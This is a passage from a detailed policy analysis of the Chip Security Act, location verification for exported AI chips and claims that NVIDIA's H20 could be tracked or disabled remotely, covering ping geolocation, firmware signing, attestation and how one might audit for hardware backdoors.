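The Chip Security Act was about chips' location, and Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) noted that it would not mandate kill switches. Foster's separate idea of preventing unlicensed chips from booting came closest to what Reber attacked. There was some reason to fear that Congress would go further, because the Senate bill, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy describes it, would have had the Commerce and Defense departments study ways to "modify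 the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the legislation, quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The comparison with Clipper is weak when applied to a location check. Clipper existed to expose the content of private conversations. According to the Action Fund, a ping-based check would place a chip within about 50 miles without revealing what it was computing. If an attacker took over the timing servers, the likely result would be false or stolen location data, but the chips would keep working.

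The Action Fund overstates the contrast between its "transparent" proposal and Clipper, which it calls a "secret government program". Clipper's encryption algorithm was classified, but the White House announced the chip publicly, explained the escrow scheme and invited comment, and the project still failed.

NVIDIA's defenders have a better argument than the analogy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that American and allied governments would use the same chips, so a flaw in the location mechanism could reveal where sensitive military or government systems are. It also warns that attackers could use the mechanism to break into the chip. The first danger is plausible, particularly if one organisation held the location records for every chip. The second depends on the software. Attackers could do little with a program that only signs a random number and returns it, but much more with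 one that can also change the chip's settings. Industry groups separately objected that nobody had shown that location checks work at global scale.

### What if the control is not secret?

"There is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor", Reber wrote, and few security specialists would disagree. But that claim covers only secret backdoors, and he described his target as controls that can disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. A disclosed shutdown function falls outside that description, though the user might still have no real choice about accepting it.

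James Comey, then director of the FBI, made a similar distinction about encryption, asking for a "front door" with clear legal rules instead of a backdoor. Abelson and colleagues replied that making the access public does not remove the main risks. Thieves still want the keys, the system is still more complex, and other governments can demand the same access. For chips, the last risk is a problem for the United States. If it can require a shutdown function in chips that it exports, China could require one in chips that Chinese companies sell abroad, or demand shared control over the one in NVIDIA's chips as a condition of entering the Chinese market.

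Their warning that police access is hard to test because police normally use it covertly applies less well to chip controls, which need not be covert. A manufacturer could publish the control's design, let customers run trial commands on spare chips and pay researchers to attack it. Such testing would considerably reduce the risk of hidden flaws, but it would not protect owners from a government that used the control as designed.

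### The power NVIDIA already has

A kill switch would be less novel than the post implies. Chips accept new firmware only if it carries a valid cryptographic signature, and a company that holds the signing key, as NVIDIA does for its own firmware, could in principle sign an update that stops a chip from working. In a 2016 essay reproduced by MacSurfer, Leif Ryge argued that almost every software update system already depends on "golden keys", single points of failure that let whoever controls them take over a user's machine. His example was the FBI's demand that Apple sign software to disable a security feature on an iPhone. Apple said the FBI wanted to force it to build a backdoor, but Ryge argued that Apple already had one because it held the signing key. In *Is Apple's Cloud Key Vault a crypto backdoor?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green saw the same weakness in Apple's cloud storage of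 users' keys, noting that a company with the signing keys could potentially reprogram the protected hardware.

This is a serious problem for the argument that single-point controls are "always" a bad idea. It also does not address Chinese buyers' worry about later updates.

NVIDIA could fairly reply that the two powers differ in practice. Ryge himself observes that an attacker who wants to use a malicious update must deliver it as well as make it look authentic. The operator of a data centre can delay an update, try it on a few machines first or keep the chips cut off from the internet. Whoever controls a kill switch already inside the chip only has to send the command. Unlike a kill switch, updates also protect the chip's owner, and they are indispensable for security, since vendors delivered many of the fixes for Spectre and Meltdown that way.

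Ryge proposed requiring many people in different legal jurisdictions to sign each update, so that no single company or government could approve one alone. This would address the Chinese concern more directly than a denial does. Reber did not propose it, and it would have required NVIDIA to give up some control over its products.

### The exception for optional software

Reber rejected the argument that kill switches are like the popular phone features for locating a lost handset or erasing it remotely, because "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He added that NVIDIA had always supported software for diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and patching, provided that users know about it and consent. He compared a hard-wired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

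The distinction combines two questions: whether a function is in hardware or software, and whether the owner can refuse it. The post leaves much unresolved when the two are considered separately.

| | The owner can refuse it or turn it off | The owner cannot refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Accepted: diagnostics, monitoring, patching | Not addressed: a location check that a law or sales contract requires |
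| Hardware | Not addressed: a built-in key that the owner uses for attestation | Rejected: a hard-wired kill switch |

The Action Fund quotes Reber's sentence about optional features to support location checks, arguing that NVIDIA could add the checks through a software update that owners would control. This answers his objection to hardware but does not fully meet his requirement of consent, because an owner who must run the software to keep buying chips has little choice but to agree.

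The exception had clear commercial value for NVIDIA. Operators of large data centres want to know which of their chips are overheating, failing or idle, and NVIDIA promotes monitoring tools to them. A promise that its products would never report anything would have cast doubt on that business. Software also lets the company sell the same hardware to customers with different needs. A cloud provider that wants to prove where its chips are can install a location tool, while a Chinese buyer who fears tracking can leave it out. A circuit built into the chip goes to every buyer, and NVIDIA cannot remove it if a government objects.

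The exception also meant that NVIDIA could oppose a mandate for built-in controls and still develop a location tool to offer Washington without contradicting the post. It later developed such a tool with Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips. Reber did not say whether such software would still count as optional if NVIDIA itself made it a condition of sale.

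## The case for requiring location verification

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has published one of the fullest defences of the Chip Security Act, argues that companies exporting advanced AI chips should have to verify that the chips stay where they are allowed to be. This requirement is narrower than a kill switch, and the fund says in reply to NVIDIA's slogan that the bill's supporters don't want kill switches either.

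### Smuggling and the shortage of inspectors

The argument starts with the scale of chip diversion to China. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a CAIS Action Fund briefing, includes an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced AI chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, into China in 2024. But NVIDIA told *MIT Technology Review* in October 2026 that governments and media had found "insignificant diversion", which it called "a drop in the bucket" next to the computing power China already has. The news site Bot Mutiny reported the statement in *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), its account of the magazine's article.

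The 140,000 chips equal about 8% of annual Chinese demand for the H20, which is 1.8 million according to the briefing. But smugglers have little reason to bother with chips that China can buy legally. If all 140,000 had been H100s, they would have had the raw computing power of about 940,000 H20s. By comparison, Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, according to the briefing.

The estimate is uncertain. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, an independent assessment from September 2026, calls diversion to China indisputable but says its exact volume is unknown. NVIDIA's statement is also limited, because it counts only what governments and journalists have found. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, has said that his agency catches significant smuggling but that he worries this is "just the tip of the iceberg".

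BIS also has few people to look for the rest. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a separate bill to station more export control officers abroad, according to a meeting record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). Location checks could help those officers decide where to go first, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues, but would not replace them. If a company has shipped 1,000 servers to Malaysia and the checks confirm that 960 are there, an investigator can start with the other 40.

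### Checks as an alternative to broad bans

Supporters also make a commercial argument. The Action Fund says that without a way to tell honest buyers from smugglers, the US government must either block shipments to whole regions where smuggling is a risk, which pushes honest customers there towards Chinese suppliers, or approve the shipments and accept that some chips will end up in China. With location checks, officials could approve more sales to places such as Southeast Asia and still notice when chips went missing.

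According to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, six companies that support the bill wrote to congressional leaders that it would bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets.

The bill itself offers much less. Its sponsors have written that checks may allow "increased flexibility in export controls", but no version obliges the Commerce Department to loosen anything. Drafts from the summer of 2025 mentioned faster licensing for chips with improved checks. The June 2026 text calls only for Commerce to offer incentives and recommend where controls could be more flexible. Exporters would therefore have to meet the requirement without a guaranteed benefit in return.

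That benefit would also come mostly from sales outside China. The US government restricts chips for China because it doesn't want certain Chinese users to have them, and confirming that a chip is in Shenzhen doesn't address that objection.

### What the bill would require

Huizenga and Foster introduced the House bill on 15 May 2025 with six other original cosponsors from both parties. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill, lists Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, as the lead sponsor of the Senate companion. The House text has changed a good deal since then. The table compares the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, with House versions from two later stages. The first stage includes the *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), written in July, and the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), written in August. The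 second is the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June 2026.

| | May 2025 | July and August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Commerce must require checks | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year | Within one year, after a report to Congress (210 days) and a proposed rule (270 days) |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" |
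| Methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that verifies location | Audits, company certifications, pings, or another method that Commerce accepts | The same four options |
| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible signs of diversion or tampering | The same | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone astray |
| Study of ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips | Yes | Gone by August | No |
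| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Yes |

Two of the alternatives in the July 2025 draft require no signal from the chip. Someone could visit the data centre periodically and count the chips. Or an American company that kept continuous and secure control of the chips could certify that it had accounted for all of them. A US cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia might choose this option. The Action Fund points out that these alternatives also suit "air-gapped" data centres, which are disconnected from outside networks.

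Commerce would decide which methods to accept, and the June 2026 text lets it set different requirements for different regions and companies. The duty could fall on NVIDIA, which designs its chips, but not on a manufacturer that only makes chips to another company's design. Commerce could also waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, but it would have to notify Congress 30 days in advance.

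The 2025 drafts might not have covered the H20, even though the CAC cited American tracking proposals in its summons over that chip. The drafts applied mainly to chips in category 3A090 of the US export control list, and NVIDIA designed the H20 to stay below the performance limits that define this category. The June 2026 text adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", which could include a chip like the H20.

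Foreign buyers have better reason to worry about what the US government would learn. The Action Fund says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. But every version of the bill lets Commerce verify a chip's location itself and keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, though Commerce might never use these powers.

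Some people who want controls consider the bill too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a smuggler who knew the date could move chips beforehand. This objection is sound, because an audit the owner can prepare for is much weaker evidence than an unannounced one. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, also calculates from the text the committee passed in March 2026 that improved checks might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

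### What the kill-switch clause leaves open

The June 2026 text says that nothing in the act "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require kill switches or geofencing, which here means making a chip stop or slow down outside a permitted area. The Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, similarly describes the draft bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process.

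Both descriptions are too strong. The clause means that the act can't be read as requiring Commerce to demand a kill switch. It doesn't stop Commerce from demanding one, a chipmaker from adding one voluntarily, or a later Congress from requiring one. The June 2026 text also leaves the department's other enforcement powers unchanged. If existing export control law allows Commerce to make a shutdown function a condition of a licence, the act would not change that.

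If Commerce tried to impose a kill switch under the act itself, NVIDIA could argue that Congress would hardly have written this clause if it had wanted the department to have that power, and a court might well agree. But the argument would be much weaker against a condition that Commerce imposed under a different law.

The act also requires Commerce to keep assessing possible improvements, including ways to stop owners tampering with chips and "any other method" the department thinks appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. Commerce may later require the improvements it identifies. The sponsors removed the explicit instruction to study changes to a diverted chip's functions, but "any other method" is broad enough to cover such changes.

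The clause's treatment of hardware goes further towards meeting NVIDIA's objection. Under the clause, the act does not direct Commerce to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to the chip, so a software check would be enough.

### How a ping limits a chip's distance

Of the three named methods, only pings can check thousands of chips repeatedly without anyone visiting them or relying on the owner's word. The method uses landmark servers, which are computers run by a trusted operator at known locations. It uses these instead of GPS because GPS signals often can't get through data centre walls, according to AI Frontiers, and an owner can fake them.

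The server sends the chip a random number, times the signed reply and works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

distance ≤ round-trip time × signal speed ÷ 2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore after 6 milliseconds is at most 6 × 200 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds by fibre, or more than 17 milliseconds by a radio link at the full speed of light. The chip therefore cannot be in Shenzhen unless someone has copied its key to a device closer to the server. The operator compares the distance limit with the chip's authorised location and follows up any mismatch.

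The same reply does not prove that the chip is in Singapore, because much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra are also within the 600 kilometres. This may not matter for export control, because the June 2026 text is concerned only with whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern. That term covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds.

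A slow reply cannot show that a chip is inside China, because network congestion can also delay replies from elsewhere. A chip in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to answer over a congested network, which raises the limit on its distance from the server to 3,000 kilometres and no longer excludes Shenzhen. To get a result that shows the chip is outside China, the operator can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, or use several servers, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each one.

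Precision depends on how close the nearest server is and how direct the connection is. To place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres), the Action Fund's figure, the server would need a reply within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign the number. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance from the server. This accuracy is plausible in a city with a server nearby. Few export cases need it, although it would be much harder to show that a chip is outside China if it were in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, than if it were in Singapore.

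A location check also does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or might be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A Chinese customer who rents chips abroad over the internet would not trigger an alarm, because the chips have not moved.

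CSET compared several methods on how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. It concluded that a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads, was the most robust and feasible choice. Pings should cost less than inspections as the number of chips grows. But CSET found "significant shortcomings" in location verification that it thought had received too little attention, and called the cost "non-trivial". IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier think-tank paper that helped to popularise the idea, had estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A full enforcement system with inspectors would presumably cost far more.

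CSET recommended that BIS let each responsible company choose its own method during a testing period, then decide whether to mandate one. It also wanted an independent organisation certified by BIS to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. This would make the results more credible to the US government, since a chipmaker has no incentive to discover that its customers are smugglers. It might not reassure Chinese buyers, who would see the operator as another organisation that answers to Washington.

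### Could NVIDIA do it?

The chip industry's main objection was that the proposed mechanisms were unproven. In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, CCIA and other industry groups asked lawmakers to evaluate the proposals jointly with NIST and chip companies before writing new requirements into law. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* of 3 March 2026, John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the group could not support blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He also warned that rushing to legislate could undermine global trust in American chips. NVIDIA is a member of the association.

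Foster gave a different account of NVIDIA's own view. In an interview on 12 November 2026, he told *MIT Technology Review* that company representatives had said privately that they could implement the bill's measures. "They never put anything in writing," he said, but when technical safeguards came up their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives were working with him on the technical questions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

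This is the recollection of one man, a sponsor of the bill, but it is plausible. The Action Fund quotes NVIDIA as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, notes that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. NVIDIA had also announced its own monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, nearly a year before the interview.

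Foster's account and the association's objection can both be true. The association represents many companies, and some of their chips may have less suitable security functions than NVIDIA's. A method that works on a few H100s can also have problems across hundreds of thousands of chips on different networks. And because the bill allows audits and company certifications, NVIDIA could comply with some versions of it without sending any pings. In the quotations, Foster does not specify which measures the company thought were easy.

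"Potentially infeasible" was a poor description of the bill as it stood in March 2026. By then its sponsors had listed alternatives to on-chip mechanisms and required only techniques that were feasible when the law took effect. It was fairer to call the techniques "untested" at global scale. The Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as a reason for doubt. CSET's testing period could resolve this.

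Some coverage went further than Foster. קאהאן (2026) reported in *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?*, on the Israeli news site ynet, that NVIDIA had admitted it was able to track its AI chips' locations, which sounds like an existing capability. According to Bot Mutiny and Newsroom America, Foster was talking about what NVIDIA could implement. The difference matters to the Chinese accusation because a company that could build a tracking function has not necessarily put one in the H20.

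NVIDIA was probably never concerned only with cost and feasibility. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the company treats backdoors and tracking as a single problem, because either could make customers abroad trust it less. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opponent of the bill accepts that companies may have sound commercial reasons to verify location voluntarily, but warns that a mandate would make the US government appear to be increasing its control over American AI technology.

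### From checking a chip to stopping it

Foster wants to go beyond location checks. In the November interview he said he would introduce stricter legislation in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, with a check for a valid licence before a chip could connect. This is close to the plan he described to Reuters in May 2025. The bill he and Huizenga then introduced required only location verification from the start, but it also directed Commerce to study other mechanisms, including ways to alter the functions of illicitly acquired chips, and to require any it judged appropriate.

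Researchers have proposed similar rules and some much broader ones. Petrie and colleagues' design could include a chip that works only if it is verified to be near a trusted landmark. In *The Closing Window*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, Barnett (2026) argues that governments should keep the ability to restrain AI development if they come to think it too dangerous. His plan would move all but small groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, where hardware checks would confirm that nobody was using them for prohibited training. Governments would need to know where the chips are to do this, so location checks would help with both his plan and export control.

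With one added rule, a location check could be used to disable chips. Suppose a landmark server, after a successful ping, sent the chip a signed permit valid for 30 days, and the chip's firmware would not run without one. The key, the server and the exchange of messages would stay the same, but whoever runs the server could stop a chip anywhere in the world by withholding its next permit. The compulsory firmware updates that Petrie and colleagues suggested would have the same effect, but with a longer delay.

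Buyers therefore have reason to be suspicious. A data centre keeps its chips for years, so a buyer has to consider the rules that might apply later as well as the current ones. One of the bill's sponsors has said what he would like next. Once chipmakers have distributed the software and an operator has built the servers, adding a lock would also be cheaper than starting from nothing.

This is a reason to fear a future rule, though, and a ping that only measures distance can't disable a chip. A lock would need new firmware, and a company or government would have to decide to use it. So far Congress has moved away from such a rule, since the sponsors took out the study of altered functions and added the clause on kill switches. They could reassure buyers more, without weakening enforcement much, by replacing that clause with an actual ban on remote shutdown functions. Congress would then have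 to repeal the ban openly to adopt Foster's licensing plan.

### Progress in Congress

Huizenga's draft of August 2025 was meant for that year's defence bill, but the Chip Security Act did not become law. It gained urgency in March 2026, when prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later, on 26 March, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said that if the United States was going to export advanced AI chips, it needed confidence that they would not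 reach the Chinese military.

Supporters then turned to the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks's office, reported on 15 July that a package of amendments to the Senate version would include the Chip Security Act. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would temporarily ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

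Chalfant (2026) reports in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the White House and the technology industry opposed the three bills. The White House's opposition is in tension with the administration's AI Action Plan, which had recommended exploring location verification a year earlier. The White House may have preferred to design any checks itself, or it may have objected mainly to the other two bills. Three conservative groups, including Heritage Action, urged House leaders in August to keep all three bills.

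On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the bills to the final defence package. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, after House and Senate leaders had agreed. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century.

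## Whether the H20 could be tracked or disabled from afar

Congress was debating what future chips should contain, but the CAC had asked about the H20s that NVIDIA was selling in China. Whether anyone could track or disable those chips is a question of fact. It combines three claims that need different evidence:

- The H20 contained a hidden function for tracking or disabling it.
- The H20 contained ordinary security parts that someone could use to build such a function.
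- NVIDIA could add such a function to an H20 through an update.

### What chips of the H20's generation contain

The H20, like the H100, belongs to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. With Hopper, NVIDIA introduced confidential computing, which protects data while the chip is processing it. For example, a hospital could analyse patient records on a rented Hopper GPU without letting the cloud company's administrators read them. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an NVIDIA white paper, describes the parts that make this possible. All of them are useful to the chip's owner or user, and most could also help someone else control the chip.

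| Part | Use to the owner or user | Possible use in tracking | Possible use in disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique device key | Proves that NVIDIA made the chip | Shows which chip answered a location check | Lets an order or permit apply to one chip only |
| Secure boot | Stops the chip from starting with altered firmware | Makes location code in the firmware hard to remove | Makes a lock in the firmware hard to remove |
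| Signed firmware | Keeps attackers from writing their own | Lets NVIDIA add location code | Lets NVIDIA add a lock |
| Attestation | Shows which firmware the chip is running | Provides a signed reply that a server can time | Provides evidence that a permit issuer could demand |
| Confidential computing | Hides data and code from the machine's operator | Little, though it could shield location code from the operator | Little, though it could shield a lock in the same way |

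NVIDIA burns a different private key into the fuses of each H100. It keeps the matching public key and, according to Nertney, destroys all other copies of the private key.

Secure boot already stops a chip from starting if its firmware lacks NVIDIA's signature. NVIDIA's documentation describes no similar check on location or export licences, so the boot check that Yuyuan Tantian imagined would need firmware that adds one.

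Attestation gives NVIDIA some remote influence over a chip. When a user verifies a chip's state, the user's software compares the chip's signed report with reference values from NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked the chip's certificate. NVIDIA could therefore make a particular chip fail the test remotely, but this would not stop the chip working. NVIDIA (2025) explains in its *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes that in full confidential mode the driver accepts no work until someone sets a "ready" flag, and that users can set the flag themselves. They can also leave confidential mode off, which is how the chip normally runs.

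The same release notes confirm that the H20 supports confidential computing. They list a minimum firmware version for it, alongside those for the H100, H200 and H800, in the mode that assigns one GPU to each protected virtual machine. The evidence for the other four parts is less direct. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the fused key, secure boot and signed firmware for Hopper and Blackwell GPUs generally, without singling out the H20. It also states that confidential computing "must rely on attested hardware", so an H20 without these parts could hardly support it.

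The CNAS (2024) think-tank report that Yuyuan Tantian cited had publicly drawn attention to such features a year and a half before the summons. But a chip with these features does not report its location unless it also has software to answer the pings and someone runs servers to send them. In May 2025 Reuters noted that NVIDIA had publicly claimed it could not track its products after selling them.

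### What a remote shutdown requires

To disable an H20 in Shanghai, someone in the United States would need a way to communicate with the chip, a command that the chip accepts as genuine, and a change that persists after a restart.

The most obvious difficulty is reaching the chip from outside. A GPU sits inside a server, whose main processor and network card handle outside traffic. David Leppik, a commenter on Schneier's blog, asked how a GPU that does not handle networking could receive a remote command. The command could arrive indirectly through the driver, the software on the server that operates the GPU. It could also come through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard with its own network connection, which technicians use to manage large numbers of servers. Nertney notes that these controllers can switch power on and off and update GPU firmware,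 and that access could be "catastrophic" in the wrong hands.

Both routes go through equipment that the chip's owner runs. If the owner cuts the data centre off from outside networks, a command from abroad cannot reach the chip. Clive Robinson, another commenter, pointed out that military computers are the most likely to be isolated. A kill switch would therefore be least effective against the users Washington worries about most. If the owner stays online but refuses updates, a command could still get through, but it could only trigger functions already in the chip or its software.

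Isolating chips from outside networks would not defeat every kill switch. Robinson also described a chip that needs regular encrypted permission to keep running, so cutting its connection would lock it. But such a lock is very hard to hide, because H20s in isolated data centres would all stop working and connected ones would have to keep contacting an outside server. Robinson called such systems "as obvious as a punch on the nose". Neither the CAC nor Yuyuan Tantian described an H20 that behaved this way.

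A timer needs no communication channel, but whoever set it could not later change when the chip shuts down. Yuyuan Tantian's example of 500 hours is implausible because the chips first went on sale more than a year before the summons, and one in constant use would have stopped within three weeks. A timer set for several years could still be running.

The chip must also accept the command as genuine, and it accepts firmware only if NVIDIA has signed it. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, told *Global Times* (2025), a state newspaper, that US intelligence agencies could plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's help. As a precedent, he said that US intelligence personnel had altered an American hard-disk company's firmware. Secure boot offers some protection against this, because an outsider's changes invalidate the firmware's signature. It does not protect against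 someone who has broken into NVIDIA's signing process, or against NVIDIA acting under a government order. Isolating the chip or refusing updates can keep newly signed code from reaching it, but does not change whose signature it accepts.

How long a kill switch would last depends on where it is placed. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study by IBM and Ohio State University, traces how an H100 starts up. The driver loads the firmware for the processor that manages the GPU, and NVIDIA normally ships that firmware inside its driver releases. A kill switch in that firmware would depend on the driver version the owner runs. One in the chip's permanent memory would survive a change of driver, and one in its circuits would last as long as the chip.

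Refusing updates protects against a lock that NVIDIA might add later, but not against one already present. The owner also gives up security fixes and, as Yuyuan Tantian pointed out, the latest CUDA features.

Tracking requires less than disabling, since a server only needs a timely reply from the chip, but a chip with no network connection cannot send one. In a connected data centre, the operator could see traffic going to an unfamiliar server even if it could not read the contents. Zhou suggested that hidden driver code might work out a chip's location from Wi-Fi information, but servers in data centres rarely have Wi-Fi receivers.

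### Could NVIDIA add a function later?

The H20 could probably be located from afar. The CAIS Action Fund says that a ping-based check needs only a software update, and developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Scher and Thiergart thought that remote location checks would require new chips or an extra processor, and probably better protection for the chip's key. But they were considering governments with the resources to extract a key and fake a chip's location. A software check could catch ordinary smugglers but fail against a state.

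A shutdown function is less certain. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (September 2025) refers to an earlier proposal by the same researchers for a firmware off-switch that would use security hardware already in chips. They considered this the fastest way to deploy a hardware-backed switch but warned that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it. Their stronger design would put thousands of small security blocks in each chip, each checking separately for current authorisation. It would require new generations of chips, so NVIDIA could not add it to H20s it had already sold.

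The firmware version could plausibly work on the H20, which has the same kind of security hardware, but it is only a proposal, not a working demonstration. The owner would also have to install the update, which is a small obstacle only for customers who routinely accept NVIDIA's drivers.

### What independent specialists have examined

No technical examination of the H20 appears to be public. Much of the expert comment in 2025 was about whether the accusation was plausible. Bruce Schneier reported the accusation on 7 August without assessing it. The doubts on his blog came from readers, whose arguments are worth considering but who had not tested the chip.

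The Chinese specialists quoted in *Global Times* mostly argued that a backdoor was feasible. Liu Xinran, a cybersecurity researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, was more careful. He said that NVIDIA's denial was hard to check quickly because most of the H20's design was confidential and its key drivers and firmware were closed. That is a fair description, and the same secrecy makes the accusation just as hard to confirm.

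The same article cites the example of Intel, whose processors have included a small separate controller called the Management Engine since 2008. In 2017 a Russian security company found an undocumented setting in the controller's firmware that switches it off. Analysts at Qianxin, the Chinese cybersecurity company, called this a hardware backdoor and said the NSA might have asked for it. The label is doubtful because the setting disables a component that might itself give someone access. Still, the case shows that an undocumented function can stay in a widely sold chip for years and that outsiders can sometimes find one.

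The closest examination of a related chip is Gu and colleagues' study of the H100. They intercepted messages between NVIDIA's software and the GPU, decoded 1,588 types of command, and found that some information about those commands travelled unencrypted. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. However, they were testing whether confidential computing keeps data safe and did not search for tracking or shutdown functions.

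In one test, the researchers read through the H100's register space in about 4.2 million steps. Registers are small storage locations that software uses to control a GPU or read its status. With confidential mode on, 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so the researchers could not say whether this access was harmless, and they asked the company to explain it.

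Outside research on the Hopper generation was still at an early stage in late 2026. *PAGE404* (2026) shows that customers sharing one GH200, which uses a Hopper GPU, are less isolated from each other than they should be. According to its reviewers, it was apparently the first security analysis of that GPU and its system for separating users. The paper concerns a design weakness and does not suggest that NVIDIA built in a means of remote control.

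### Why absence is hard to prove

A working example would prove that the H20 had a backdoor, but no single test can rule one out. Much of the firmware is closed. NVIDIA has published the source code of some components, including its kernel driver, but Gu and colleagues found that most elements of confidential computing were inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. Nertney says that NVIDIA began encrypting firmware on the T4, an earlier GPU, so that attackers could not easily search it for weaknesses. The encryption also makes the firmware harder for customers to search.

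Testing the chip from outside cannot make up for this, because a hidden function may wait for a trigger the testers do not know. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, trying a billion numbers a second could take 585 years. Gu and colleagues note that probing a modern GPU's internal connections is likely to damage it permanently, so a buyer who opens a chip to inspect it this way cannot rely on using it afterward.

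Experts would also need to check that the chip they inspect matches both the design they reviewed and the chips that customers receive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists part of this as an unsolved research problem: determining whether a scan of a chip's physical layout matches the code that describes its design.

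NVIDIA could still offer much better evidence than a denial. It could let independent experts search the firmware's source code for tracking or shutdown functions, then compile the code themselves and compare the result with the firmware that NVIDIA distributes. Each owner could then use attestation to check that a chip was running the reviewed version. Attestation alone only confirms that the firmware is NVIDIA's, so a chip with an official lock would pass. Even the combined check depends on the chip's report being accurate, and it would not detect hidden circuits or cover the next update.

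An independent audit could cover the company as well as the code, checking who can sign firmware, how many people must approve a release and whether the records match the versions that NVIDIA shipped. This would make secret changes harder. But an auditor might not learn about a confidential government order, and Beijing would have little reason to trust an auditing firm that answered to Washington.

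Sampling addresses the worry that NVIDIA might show auditors a clean chip and ship different ones. If a fraction *f* of chips has been altered and experts inspect *n* chips at random, the chance of including at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of H20s were altered, inspecting 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If only one in 1,000 were altered, the chance would fall to 26%. Both figures assume that inspectors would recognise the alteration. If NVIDIA had built a tracking or disabling function into every H20, any sample would contain it, but comparing the chips with each other would show no difference, so inspectors would need a trustworthy design to compare them with.

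Petrie and colleagues likewise wrote that rival states could trust their proposed design only if it were fully open source and auditable and all sides could monitor the supply chain, neither of which was true of the H20.

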